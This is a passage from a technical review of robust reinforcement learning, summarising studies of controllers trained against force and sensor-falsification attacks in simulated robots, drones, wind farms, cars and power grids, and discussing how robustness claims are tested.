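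As written, the ratio favors an attacker that applies almost no force. A pendulum that starts slightly off balance has some cost even without any force, so the ratio grows without limit as the force approaches zero. In practice, the program adds 1 to the estimated cost and to the estimated squared force before dividing by them. Suppose the cost is C without a force and rises by G for each unit of squared force. A stronger attack then benefits the attacker only if G is greater than C + 1. The attacker will therefore apply strong forces to machines that are easily upset and weak forces to others. The added 1 also makes the trade-off depend on the units of cost and force, although *Taming the Adversary* presents the method as having no trade-off parameter.

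The tests used a cart balancing one pole or two linked poles, with 20 training runs per method. A constant sideways force replaced the learned attacker. The table gives the average cost (lower is better) for the cart with two linked poles. The attacker's limit in training was 5.

| Test force | CoDRA | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces in training) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces in training) |
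| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

CoDRA had the lowest cost at every force, but at a force of 6 its lead was small and the pendulum fell in 78% of runs. On the single pendulum, which is easier to balance, CoDRA did worse than both RARL and training without an attacker. Its cost was 1.91 without a force, compared with 0.59 and 0.61, and 34.1 at a force of 6, compared with 28.5 and 28.8. These results are consistent with an attacker that adjusts to how easily the machine falls over, but two pendulums are too few to establish this.

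A designer could replace the force with the error in a sensor reading and leave the rest of the method unchanged, but *Taming the Adversary* does not test this. Its constant forces are also not worst-case attacks, so low cost under them is weaker evidence of robustness than a good return against a learned attacker.

### Averaging over the worst few attackers

An older approach trains the controller against several attackers so that no single one determines the result. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained a group of m attackers that push on a robot's body. In each round, they measured the controller's return against every attacker, improved the k most harmful ones, and then trained the controller on its average return against the k attackers that were most harmful after that update.

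With k = 1, the controller trains only against the worst attacker in the group. With k = m, it trains against the average of all m attackers, as an earlier method called RAP does. If the returns against four attackers are 100, 300, 500 and 800, then k = 2 gives an objective of 200, the average of the two lowest returns. If the attacker that reduces the return to 100 is unrealistic, it still affects training but doesn't determine the whole strategy.

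A group of attackers can also help with k = 1. Dong and colleagues prove that the best controller is then the same as with a single, perfectly trained attacker, so any benefit comes from a better search. A single attacker can get stuck at a stationary point, and training several gives more chances to find a damaging attack. They also write that the number of attackers needed is modest, but the theorem they cite gives a minimum number, so it doesn't show that a small group is enough.

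The final test used new attackers trained against each finished controller. The table gives the normalised return without a disturbance and under the worst attacker.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 0.78 / 0.42 | 0.77 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| One attacker (RARL) | 0.79 / 0.54 | 0.72 / 0.19 | 0.84 / 0.34 |
| Average of all attackers (RAP) | 0.84 / 0.70 | 0.76 / 0.24 | 0.43 / 0.34 |
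| Average of the worst k | 0.95 / 0.84 | 0.87 / 0.52 | 0.84 / 0.68 |

Averaging over the worst k gave the highest return under attack on all three robots and barely reduced natural return. On Walker2d, the natural returns of two methods had standard deviations above 0.4, so small differences there mean little. All of these attackers applied forces. The procedure would work just as well with attackers that falsify readings, but the drone example showed that robustness to forces does not always provide robustness to sensor attacks.

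### Attacked experience with ordinary learning targets

Another way to soften an attack is to let it affect the controller's experience but not its learning target. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested this with Q-learning in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. In Q-learning, a controller learns the value of each action and normally picks the one with the highest value, called the greedy choice.

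They started from an existing pessimistic method that tracks every true state compatible with the readings so far. Suppose a drone's sensor gives its distance to the goal as 5 metres and the attack budget is 1 metre. The true distance must be between 4 and 6 metres, and after the drone moves 2 metres towards the goal, it must be between 2 and 4. If the next reading is 2 metres, which allows distances from 1 to 3, only those between 2 and 3 remain. The controller then finds each action's lowest value over the remaining distances and picks the action whose lowest value is highest.

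The pessimistic method applies this worst-case rule both when it acts and when it computes the target for learning. The new variant, PB-GT, applies the rule only to acting during training. It learns from the ordinary target,

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

where s′ is the true next state, and it acts greedily once training is over. This makes the finished controller as fast as an ordinary one.

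Venkatesh and colleagues tested all combinations on a 5-by-5 grid, with 500 training runs. The controller loses 1 point per step, gains 10 for reaching the gold and loses 10 for hitting the bomb. The attacker can report a neighbouring cell as the current one, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. The last column shows each training run's lowest return across 22 conditions (21 learned attackers and no attack), averaged over the runs.

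| Learning method | Rule in use | No attack | Worst of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Greedy | 7 | −969 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 7 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Worst-case | −732 | −848 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | Worst-case | −687 | −744 |

PB-GT with its greedy rule did about as badly under attack as ordinary Q-learning because its target contains no attack. With enough data, the learned values therefore approach those of the unattacked problem, and attacked experience only changes which states the controller visits during training. Most of the protection came from using the worst-case rule when the controller runs, and pessimistic targets added a smaller gain.

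On CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the worst-case rule worked even with values from ordinary training. Under random errors, it kept the return at the maximum of 500, while the greedy rule averaged 291 with the same values. But PB-GT averaged only 131 under random errors, and its return without an attack was 418, compared with 500 for ordinary training. The worst-case rule took about 34 times as long per decision, though only about a millisecond.

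These results concern controllers that pick the highest-valued action, so they don't rule out a benefit from attacked experience in methods such as PPO. Unlike PB-GT's objective, BARPO's directly rewards the controller for choosing good actions when the reading is false.

### When the real budget differs from the trained one

All of these methods require assuming a limit on the attack's strength. They differ in how much they depend on that limit and in whether anyone has tested them at other limits.

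| Method | What the designer sets | Evidence at other attack strengths |
|---|---|---|
| BARPO | Budget ε and weight κ | None: each robot had one budget for training and testing |
| Reward-preserving attacks | Maximum size and fraction α | High returns over a range of sizes on HalfCheetah |
| CoDRA | Largest force | Small lead at a force 20% above the limit |
| Worst-k average | Strength of the attackers, m and k | Tests varied mass and friction instead |
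| Worst-case rule in use | Budget ε or an upper limit on it | Far too cautious on the small grid without an attack |

Reward-preserving training has the best evidence of tolerating a wrong guess about attack strength, because the controller meets many attack sizes in training. The maximum size still matters. If it is so large that the worst attack destroys all reward everywhere, every route has the same worst case, and training no longer teaches the controller to prefer safer routes. The experiments worked best with a maximum of 0.3 for calculating the worst case and occasional attacks of up to 0.5. These limits apply to the overall length of the error across all components of the reading, so they are not comparable with BARPO's budget of 0.15 for each component of HalfCheetah's reading.

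The worst-case rule is the most sensitive to the assumed attack budget because it uses that budget at every decision. If the real budget is larger, the true state may lie outside the set that the controller considers, and the rule's guarantee no longer holds. If the real budget is smaller, the controller guards against states it cannot be in. On the small grid with no attack, the set contained between three and four cells on average, and about 70% of the pessimistic controller's runs reached the limit of 1,000 steps. Even when the assumed budget is correct, the rule can perform poorly if the budget is large. On CartPole, in tests with two training runs and constant errors in the pole's angle and speed, the rule's return fell from 500 at a budget of 0.05 to 140 at 0.10 and 9 at 0.15.

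We can calculate how a wrong guess about the attacker's budget affects the one-variable drone. With a = 0.8, the earlier rule that subtracts the assumed budget from each reading always brings the drone home if the guess is correct. If the designer assumes one metre and the attacker can manage two, the attacker can hold the drone 0.8 metres away indefinitely. If the designer assumes two metres and nobody attacks, a distant drone is 1.6 metres from its goal after one step instead of 0.8, but it still drifts home. Overestimating the budget is therefore the less harmful mistake on a machine that settles by itself.

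With a = 1.2, the same kind of caution is harmful even when nobody attacks. If the controller assumes a budget of one metre and applies a gain of 1.2 to the reduced reading, the drone drifts to 1.2 metres from its goal and stays there. The plain gain of 1.2 is both the fastest and the least exposed whatever the budget, so the designer of this controller does not need to know the budget.

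## Results in simulated plants, vehicles and robots

Benchmark robots such as Hopper are convenient for comparing training methods, but they aren't realistic targets for an attack. Other researchers have trained controllers for simulated wind farms, drones, cars and power grids, and one group tested its controller on a real walking robot.

All of these studies train on a single scalar reward. This reward is one quantity in the wind-farm and car studies and a fixed-weight sum of several task terms in the others. None of them optimises natural return and worst-case return as separate objectives. Unlike RADAR, which limits grid voltage violations, none sets a limit on safety violations.

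| System | What the attacker changes | What the reward contains | What only the tests measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farm | Wind, angle and power readings | Power | Power without an attack |
| Drone flying to a point | Readings of five sensors | Distance to goal, jumps, tilt, abrupt commands | Crashes, completed missions |
| Drone in traffic | Reported position | Collisions, progress, closeness to traffic | Missions completed in time |
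| Walking robot | Orientation estimate, commands, forces | Speed tracking, foot clearance, torque | Falls |
| Electric cars | Battery current, received acceleration | Distance between cars | Battery state |
| Grid connections | Power lines | Energy losses, generator changes, blackouts | Time until a blackout |
| Grid voltage | Voltage readings | Voltage deviation, losses, switching | Voltage violations |

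The share of training runs under attack also sets a balance, even if the designer doesn't think of it as a weight. If a share p of the runs includes an attack, training maximises

(1 − p)·natural return + p·return under attack

The walking robot's controller met attacks in 5% of its runs. The most robust wind-farm controller met them in all of its runs.

### A wind farm

A wind turbine slows the air behind it, so the next turbine downwind produces less power. Turning the front turbine slightly out of the wind pushes this wake aside and can raise their combined power. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues trained controllers to do this for two simulated turbines. The controller adjusts the turbines' angles every ten seconds. Its reward is the farm's power relative to a baseline in which both turbines face the wind.

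The attacker can falsify the wind speed by up to 4 metres per second, the wind direction by up to 10 degrees, a turbine's angle by up to 20 degrees and its power by up to 0.5 megawatts. Each error starts at zero and changes by at most a tenth of its limit per step, so it takes at least 100 seconds to reach that limit. A test run lasts 2,000 seconds. The attacker receives the true readings, and its reward is the negative of the controller's.

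Quick and colleagues compared three training schedules:

- In the Arms Race, controllers and attackers take turns. Each new controller trains only against the latest attacker.
- In Synthetic Self Play, they also take turns, but the controller's opponent in each run is a random pick from all earlier attackers and a source of random noise.
- In Self-Play, the controller and the attacker learn at the same time.

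For comparison, the researchers trained another controller with random noise and a constant error of random size. They then tested the best controller from each schedule against the strongest attackers from all three schedules.

The Arms Race controller still produced 7.9% more power than the baseline in its worst case, while the noise-trained controller produced 39% less. A controller trained with either Synthetic Self Play or Self-Play lost 32%, but the text doesn't specify which. In one test, the attacker made the rear turbine's power read zero, and the noise-trained controller called for angles so extreme that they would probably have broken a real machine. Against the same attacker, the Arms Race controller produced 15.8% more power than the baseline.

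A limit on the angles might have prevented much of the 39% loss without adversarial training. The same tests included a conventional controller that computes the angles from the measured wind and a wake model. Its turbines always turn relative to the true wind direction, so false readings could cancel its gains but not push it below the baseline. Against several attackers, it performed close to the baseline.

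Training against new attackers also made controllers lose skills. In the Arms Race, later controllers generally did worse in clean conditions, although the decline was uneven. The controller from round 6 could no longer cope with random noise, and the one from round 9 could no longer work properly without an attack. This may be because p was 100%, so training didn't reward skills that the latest attacker didn't test. Synthetic Self Play had the best clean performance in nearly every round, probably because earlier opponents remained in training, but it too collapsed after round 8. The attackers also lost skills, as later ones from both turn-taking schedules disturbed the conventional controller less than the first ones had.

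Skills gained in one round can be lost in another, so the choice of round matters. Quick and colleagues chose the controller with the best average result against the attackers they had already trained, and they didn't train a new attacker against it, so the 7.9% is probably optimistic. They also warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results.

The wind also varied little, with its true direction staying within 3 degrees of the line between the turbines and its speed between 6 and 7 metres per second. A controller could learn to ignore the wind sensors under these conditions, but that would not work at a real site.

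### Drones and the case for ARMOR

Dash and colleagues designed ARMOR to avoid two weaknesses of adversarial training, its cost and its poor protection against unfamiliar attacks. ARMOR gives the controller a corrected estimate of the drone's state instead of the raw sensor readings. Training has two stages:

1. A neural network called the teacher encoder receives the sensor readings together with facts that only the simulator knows, such as which sensor is under attack and how large the error is. It compresses them into a latent state of 20 numbers, with a measure of uncertainty. The controller learns by PPO to fly using this latent state.
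2. A student encoder receives only the last 200 readings. It learns to reproduce the teacher's latent state and to lead the controller to the same actions. The controller itself stays unchanged, and in flight the student replaces the teacher.

If the GPS position is wrong by 5 metres, the teacher is given the size of the error and can subtract it. The student isn't given this, but the recent history may show a change in position without a matching velocity. Both encoders also learn to identify the type of attack, which encourages them to separate the false part of a reading from the drone's real motion.

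Dash and colleagues compared ARMOR with RARL and with a hybrid of a learned controller and a conventional stabiliser. They counted a mission as completed if the drone ended within 5 metres of its goal. The hybrid completed only 30% to 62% of missions when a single sensor was attacked. For ARMOR and RARL, the table shows the percentage of missions completed, then the percentage that ended in a crash.

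| Attack | RARL | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| GPS, drift of up to 20 m | 82 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| Gyroscope, up to 90° | 78 / 0 | 83 / 0 |
| Accelerometer, up to 1 m/s² | 80 / 0 | 83 / 0 |
| Magnetometer, up to 90° | 92 / 0 | 94 / 0 |
| Optical flow, up to 0.5 m/s | 83 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| GPS error that grows slowly | 63 / 18 | 81 / 0 |
| Gyroscope, after training on GPS attacks only | 0 / 60 | 60 / 0 |
| Gyroscope and accelerometer, after training on GPS attacks only | 0 / 75 | 50 / 10 |
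| GPS, after training on gyroscope attacks only | 5 / 70 | 70 / 5 |
| GPS and accelerometer, after training on gyroscope attacks only | 5 / 80 | 55 / 8 |

In the first five rows, ARMOR leads by only 2 to 7 percentage points. The stronger evidence for it comes from the slowly growing errors and the attacks missing from training, where the difference is far too large to be due to chance. ARMOR also trained faster, reaching a return of 2,100 under attack in fewer than 600,000 steps, while RARL needed about 1.2 million.

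In normal flight, ARMOR matched the performance of both the undefended controller and a conventional PID controller. But Dash and colleagues don't report RARL's return without attacks, so their study can't show that ARMOR reduces normal performance less than adversarial training does.

Part of ARMOR's advantage may come from memory. Slow drift is hard to detect from a single reading, and Zhang and colleagues had found that memory helps adversarially trained controllers. Dash and colleagues don't describe any memory in their RARL controller, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of memory from the effect of the teacher.

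A more serious gap is that all the attacks followed preset patterns such as drifts, oscillations and random errors. The student encoder is a neural network that reads the false data, so a white-box attacker could search for a sequence of readings that misleads it, but the study did not test this. ARMOR therefore resisted a range of plausible attacks well, but its worst-case return is unknown.

Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) found in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* that adversarial training can carry over to a new kind of attack. Their simulated drone flies to a destination through moving traffic. They start with a controller trained against an opponent that interferes with its actions, then falsify its sensor readings with an attack budget that grows from 2 to 5 in steps of 0.25. At each stage, they adjust the critic to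 keep the distribution of its prediction errors close to that of the previous stage, which is meant to prevent the kind of forgetting that occurred in the wind farm.

The finished controller reached its destination within 500 steps in 99% to 100% of runs with a constant error in the GPS position, which it hadn't met in training. The best of the other robust methods did so in 20% to 24% of runs. The undefended controller did better than several of those methods, so making a controller robust to one attack can make it more vulnerable to another.

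Success here means arriving in time, not avoiding collisions. A second test came closer to measuring safety. It shifted the drone's reported position away from the nearest obstacle, making the obstacle seem farther off. The error could reach 8 metres but had to build up gradually. The new controller had the highest reward and needed up to 22% fewer steps than the best robust alternative. It also had the smallest gap between apparent and true distance to obstacles, which Panda and colleagues interpret as resistance to deception. A simpler explanation is that the error has less time to grow when a drone passes an obstacle quickly.

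Whether ARMOR or gradual adversarial training copes better with unfamiliar attacks is unknown, since nobody has compared the two on the same drone.

### A walking robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to make the four-legged robot ANYmal fall over. An attacker rewarded with the negative of the controller's reward failed to do so, because the controller's reward is zero after a fall, whereas clumsy walking keeps adding penalties. The attacker therefore earned the most reward by keeping the robot upright and making it walk badly.

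The alternative attacker loses a point for every time step the robot stays up. Smaller rewards for making the robot tilt, shake or overload its joints help the attacker find a way to cause a fall. A penalty on the size of the attacker's network weights keeps the false signals smooth. Without this penalty, the attacker switched rapidly between the largest positive and negative errors, which real sensor errors rarely do.

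The main target was a controller from the team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics contest. The attacker could change the robot's estimated orientation by up to 3 degrees, its commanded speed by up to 0.5 metres per second, and the forces on its feet by up to 15 newtons. The orientation limit is realistic because the robot's own estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees on flat indoor ground.

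At this attack budget, attacking orientation readings, commands or forces alone did not make the robot fall, but attacking any two together did. On the real robot, Shi and colleagues combined false orientation readings with false commands. The robot lost its balance when the orientation error could reach 3 degrees but not when it was limited to 2 degrees, as in simulation.

They then continued the controller's training in simulation, with attacks in 5% of the runs and random disturbances in the rest. New attackers trained against the improved controller could not make it fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. It also withstood these attacks on the real robot. The average error in following speed commands rose only slightly, by at most 0.008 metres per second across four kinds of terrain. The small share of attacked runs probably helped limit this increase, since Shi and colleagues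 warn that a high share makes the robot overcautious.

This is stronger evidence than the wind-farm result because the attackers were new, although a failed search doesn't prove that no successful attack exists. Shi and colleagues showed this risk with a simpler controller trained only with pushes from roughly in front and behind. The first attacker learned to push it over from one side. After retraining, the controller resisted those pushes, but a second attacker succeeded from the other side. The controller needed another round of training to resist pushes from both sides.

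Ordinary testing might have missed such weaknesses. Four standard tests with random pushes never made a simple controller fall in 1,000 trials, while a learned attacker with the same force limit made it fall every time. Shi and colleagues also invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack a simulated robot by joystick for five minutes each, and only three made it fall.

The attacker did not alter the 208 terrain-height measurements that the main controller reads, so the part of the controller that uses them remained untested. *Keep on Going* (2025) extends the approach to a humanoid robot with a laser-based terrain map and includes attacks on the robot's perception.

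### Electric cars

In *Secure Control of Connected and Autonomous Electrified Vehicles Under Adversarial Cyber-Attacks*, Vyas and Dey (2025) trained a controller to correct another controller's mistakes. In their simulation, an electric car follows another and receives the leader's acceleration by radio. The following car's battery controller relies on a current sensor. The attacker adds 10 m/s² (about 1 g) to the reported acceleration and makes the current read 2 amperes too low. Both errors push the car to drive harder than it should, and without a defence it came dangerously close to the leader.

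The learned defender adds an acceleration correction of up to 10 m/s² in either direction. It observes a residual (the difference between the car's measured motion and a model's prediction) and the error in the distance between the cars. The reward, which doesn't depend on comfort or energy use, is 10 for each step on which the distance is within 1 metre of its target and −1,000 for every other step.

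With the defender, the gap between the cars stayed close to its normal course. In separate tests, the car kept a safe distance against false accelerations of up to 15 m/s² and current errors of up to 40 amperes. Vyas and Dey trained the defender on many combinations of attacks but used no learned attacker. They compared it only with no defence, so it is unclear whether a simpler method would have done as well.

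The defender computes the residual from a model of the leading car that supplies its speed and acceleration without any false data. A car with such a model could use the model's acceleration and ignore the radio message. The defender also assumes that the car's own readings of distance, speed and acceleration are accurate, so the study doesn't cover attacks on those sensors. If the model is accurate, the defence doesn't affect normal driving, because the correction is zero whenever the residual is zero.

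### Power grids

Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) found in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* that adversarial training improved a grid controller's performance both with and without an attack. Schott and colleagues cite the study as evidence that adversarial training is an effective defence for grids. However, the attacker in the study changes the grid's dynamics by cutting power lines and does not falsify any readings.

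The controller reconnects power lines and adjusts generators to prevent blackouts at low cost. Each step represents five minutes, and the attacker may cut one line every 50 steps, chosen from about a sixth of the lines. Pan and colleagues first trained an attacker against a controller that had won a competition. They then kept the attacker fixed and trained the controller further under its attacks. This is simpler than training the two alternately, which they left for later work.

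The table gives the average score, then the number of steps before a blackout, out of a maximum of 864. A controller that does nothing on an unattacked grid scores 0, and perfect operation scores 100.

| Attacker in training | No attack | Random cuts | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 / 738 | −72.1 / 65 | −76.5 / 46 |
| Random cuts | 42.2 / 746 | −60.2 / 102 | −85.7 / 24 |
| Random, favouring heavily loaded lines | 44.9 / 776 | −69.3 / 91 | −82.8 / 39 |
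| Learned | 56.3 / 864 | −24.1 / 308 | −39.0 / 333 |

Training against the learned attacker extended operation under its attacks from about four hours to 28 hours, and the controller never caused a blackout when nobody attacked. Extra training time alone doesn't explain these improvements, because training against random cuts barely raised the score without an attack. But the protection is incomplete, since a score of −39 is still far worse than doing nothing on an unattacked grid. Pan and colleagues also didn't train a new attacker against the improved controller.

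A controller that performs better in normal operation can be more fragile under attack. The competition winner scored 47.9 without an attack, and the third-placed controller scored 2.7. Under an attacker trained against the winner, the winner scored −81.7 and the third-placed controller −64.9. This attacker had an advantage against the winner, but the winner also scored lower than the third-placed controller under an attacker trained against another, weaker controller.

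The attack that favours heavily loaded lines comes from Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*. They tested controllers from the same series of competitions and found that some of the adversarially trained ones acted preventively. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) also tests an existing grid controller under disturbances but doesn't train a new one.

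The voltage study by Chung and Zhang is the closest successor for false readings. They trained one controller without attacks, one with single-step attacks and one with 20-step attacks, then tested all three for 50 simulated days. The table gives the average reward and, for the attacks, the total number of voltage violations.

| Attack in training | No attack | Single-step attack | 20-step attack |
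|---|---|---|---|
| None | −7.11 | −23.34 / 3,000 | −19.96 / 5,437 |
| Single-step | −6.88 | −9.43 / 0 | −10.35 / 257 |
| 20-step | −6.73 | −9.16 / 0 | −8.49 / 0 |

Training on the 20-step attack eliminated violations under both attacks and slightly increased the reward when there was no attack. Pan and colleagues also found that resistance to attack and reward without an attack improved together.

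Some of this improvement probably has little to do with attacks. The controller trained without them caused 650 violations even without an attack, more than either of the other two did under any attack in the table. It also learned more slowly. Chung and Zhang suggest that false readings exposed the other two controllers to more varied conditions. If so, a better-trained ordinary controller might have matched their natural return, and the experiment can't rule out a trade-off between performance and robustness.

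Wear on the equipment is another possible drawback. The controller trained on the 20-step attack switched devices 6.2 times per step under that attack and 8.7 times per step under the single-step attack. Chung and Zhang give no switching figures for operation without an attack, which is how a grid runs most of the time.

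## How claims of robustness are checked

An attack test can expose a controller's weaknesses without showing that it is robust, because an untried attack might do more damage. If the most damaging attack tried leaves a return of 2,000, the true worst-case return is 2,000 or less. Likewise, the highest safety cost found is only a lower limit on the true worst case. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for controllers that use a learned model of their surroundings, notes that a defence's apparent robustness can depend strongly on the test procedure.

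The published figures for WocaR, the method with a worst-case critic, vary widely. Liang and colleagues reported the original results in 2022, and Li and colleagues retested the method in 2025. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou report the largest test in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026). The table gives WocaR's return under the most damaging attack in each study.

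| Robot | Original study | 2025 retest | 2026 retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,390 | 1,171 | 596 |
| Walker2d | 2,722 | 1,064 | 185 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,269 | 2,270 | −89 |

Stronger attacks are only one possible reason for the decline. Andam and colleagues trained WocaR without the plain smoothness penalty that earlier studies had combined with other methods. They also found an error in the noisy gradient search of the original smoothness penalty code that carried over to all later codebases. In addition, they found that WocaR's published code left out the part that makes the penalty stricter in critical states.

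### A sound test

A test that addresses these problems has five parts:

1. The tester freezes the finished controller and trains new attackers against it.
2. The tester tries several kinds of attacker, each with many training settings.
3. The attackers have different aims, including low return, high safety cost and high reward.
4. The attack budget ε runs from zero to well beyond the value used in training.
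5. The report gives every objective at each budget, along with its spread over repeated training of the controller.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) freezes the controller after training, optimises an attacker against it and reports the results over five random seeds.

An attack that works well against one controller may fail against another. Andam and colleagues attacked six defended controllers with 432 versions of the learned attacker PA-AD that differed only in their training settings. The strongest 5% of versions against one controller overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. Tuning an attack on one controller and reusing it on others therefore makes those others look more robust than they are.

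Measured robustness also depends on the kind of attacker. On Walker2d, the PA-ATLA controller's return was 4,701 under the strongest attacker of the type used in ATLA, but only 1,624 under an attacker that trains a critic for the frozen controller and uses it to search for harmful sensor readings.

Andam and colleagues ran 2,328 learned attackers against each controller, where earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. Testing six methods took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot, or almost a year on a single core. They also tried random samples of 7 to 56 settings for one type of attacker, which never produced a stronger attack than the full search, though larger samples came closer. Their results may still somewhat overstate robustness, because they chose each method's training settings using the same attackers that produced the final scores.

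Testers can check how well they are searching for attacks by varying the attack budget ε. A larger budget permits every attack that a smaller one does, so the true worst-case return of a frozen controller cannot rise with ε. If the measured return rises, the search has found a weaker attack at the larger budget, and the tester can reuse the stronger one from the smaller budget.

### Measures that mislead

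Measuring robustness by the percentage of return lost under attack favours controllers that earn little even without an attack. On Ant, worst-case training lost less than 4% and BARPO lost 44%, so worst-case training does better by this measure, but BARPO still earned far more under attack.

A controller can have a safety cost of zero because it does nothing. In one Drone-Run test by Liu and colleagues, a controller that hardly moved had zero cost and a reward of 0.3, while the undefended controller had a reward of 346 without an attack.

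Total cost can also fall because runs end early. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* reports this on Drone-Circle. As the attack budget grew from 0.01 to 0.20, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, while the share of runs that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. A full run of 300 steps at 0.092 per step has a total cost of about 28, while a run that ends after 60 steps at 0.264 per step has a total of about 16. A test therefore needs to include the cost per step and the number of early endings as well as the total cost.

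Averaging over attackers can hide rare but catastrophic failures. When Andam and colleagues ranked five controllers under 432 attacks, a controller with catastrophic failures came first by both mean and median, ahead of one that had none. They recommend using the lowest return and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return under the worst few per cent of attackers.

The cut-off for CVaR, the average result over a chosen share of the worst attackers, can change how training methods rank. On Walker2d, Advis, a training method introduced in the same paper as this comparison, beat the smoothness penalty when the average covered the worst 1% or 2% of attackers. The smoothness penalty did better when the average covered a larger share.

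CVaR also depends on how many weak attackers are in the test. Suppose 5 of 100 attackers reduce the return to zero and the others leave it at 3,000. The CVaR, taken here as the average return under the worst 5% of attackers, is zero. Adding 100 harmless attackers raises it to 1,500, although the controller is no safer. Adding them doesn't change the lowest return.

### RoAd-RL and RobustRLlib

Shared software makes it easier to test different controllers in the same way. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents a library and benchmark released in June 2026. It tests six controllers, trained with three learning algorithms to land a simulated spacecraft or drive on a simulated highway. Its defences filter the readings before the controller receives them, for example by averaging the last three, and don't involve adversarial training.

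The benchmark covers 192 combinations of controller, attack and defence at five attack budgets (ε) from 0 to 0.05, using 115,200 test runs. Its main score is the area under the curve of return against ε, divided by the area for the controller with no attack or defence, so a score of 1 means no loss.

Some filters did more harm than the attacks. Without a filter, one spacecraft controller trained with a form of Q-learning scored between 0.79 and 0.92 under the three attacks. With a detector that replaces suspicious readings with older ones, it scored about −2 under all three. Because the score barely changed from one attack to another, the detector was probably the main problem.

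The effect of averaging over time varied between tasks in Mohan and colleagues' results, although they describe the method as consistently strong. It raised the SAC spacecraft controller's score from 0.59 to 0.75 under the most damaging attack. On the highway, the SAC controller scored about 1.0 under every attack without a filter, but about 0.54 with averaging.

The score is also unreliable for weak controllers. The PPO spacecraft controller scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack, so the false readings appeared to help it. Mohan and colleagues explain that this controller was barely better than random to begin with, and they don't count the result as robustness. The PPO highway controller scored 1.000 in every reported combination, even with filters that badly harmed other controllers. It may have taken the same actions whatever the reading.

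The attacks in RoAd-RL target only the controller, so an attacker who knew about the filter might do more damage. The three random seeds vary only the test runs, so they don't show how much retraining would change the results. Mohan and colleagues leave adversarial training and black-box attacks to future work.

The library *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) compares 17 robust learning algorithms, including the adversarial training method ATLA, under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both groups did much worse as the disturbances grew. Methods did not reliably do best against the disturbances they were designed for, so a method presented as a defence against sensor attacks still needs to be tested against them.

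### Weaknesses in safe controllers

Keeping a controller's network secret doesn't prevent effective attacks. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks*, from February 2026, the attacker had only recordings of normal operation and a simulator of the task. In a driving simulator, the attack raised the average safety cost from 0.01 to 11.9, while the return fell only from 257 to 247.

The same study attacked the controllers that Liu and colleagues released. The table gives the average cost per run at an attack budget of 0.10. MC and MR are the attackers used in training, which seek high cost and high reward respectively.

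| Controller | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Trained against MC | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Trained against MR | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Trained with random errors | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Smoothness penalty | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Smoothness penalty on MC readings | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Smoothness penalty on MR readings | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded |

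The study excluded one controller because its return without an attack was near zero. The smoothness penalties reduced harm, but they also reduced normal performance. On Drone-Run, for example, the return without an attack was 553 with a penalty and 1,137 for the undefended controller.

The poor results of adversarial training may partly reflect the attack budget, which was two to four times the budget Liu and colleagues reported for training. The study also tested only one trained controller for each entry, so some differences could be due to chance. Adversarial training would have looked much better in a test with random errors, which on Car-Circle caused a cost of 48 for the undefended controller but only 0.1 to 15 for the adversarially trained ones.

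The attack also worked on a small real robot driving around an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs, but in none of the 20 runs without an attack or the 5 with random errors. The researchers altered the processed camera data inside the system. They did not try to deceive the camera from outside, which could be much harder.

Teams of controllers have a similar weakness. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2026, studied six controllers working together on a simulated robot-hand task. The attacker had full access to the controllers and their critics. In one of the four teams tested, falsifying the readings of three controllers raised the safety cost from 0 to 21.4, while the team's reward rose slightly, from 619 to 627.

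The study also proves that the upper limit on the added cost from one attacked step grows with the square of the number of attacked controllers, but only linearly with ε. This suggests that attacking more controllers could do more harm than using larger errors. In the measurements, however, attacking three controllers instead of one multiplied the added cost by only 1.6 to 3.2, depending on the learning algorithm, while the upper limit grows ninefold.

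With two or three controllers under attack, the damage peaked at an error budget of about 0.06, so the search for harmful readings probably became less effective at larger budgets.

### Checking all readings at once

Formal verification calculates a return that no permitted sequence of sensor readings can push the controller below. The true worst-case return lies between this lower bound and the lowest return found by attacks, which search for individual harmful sequences.

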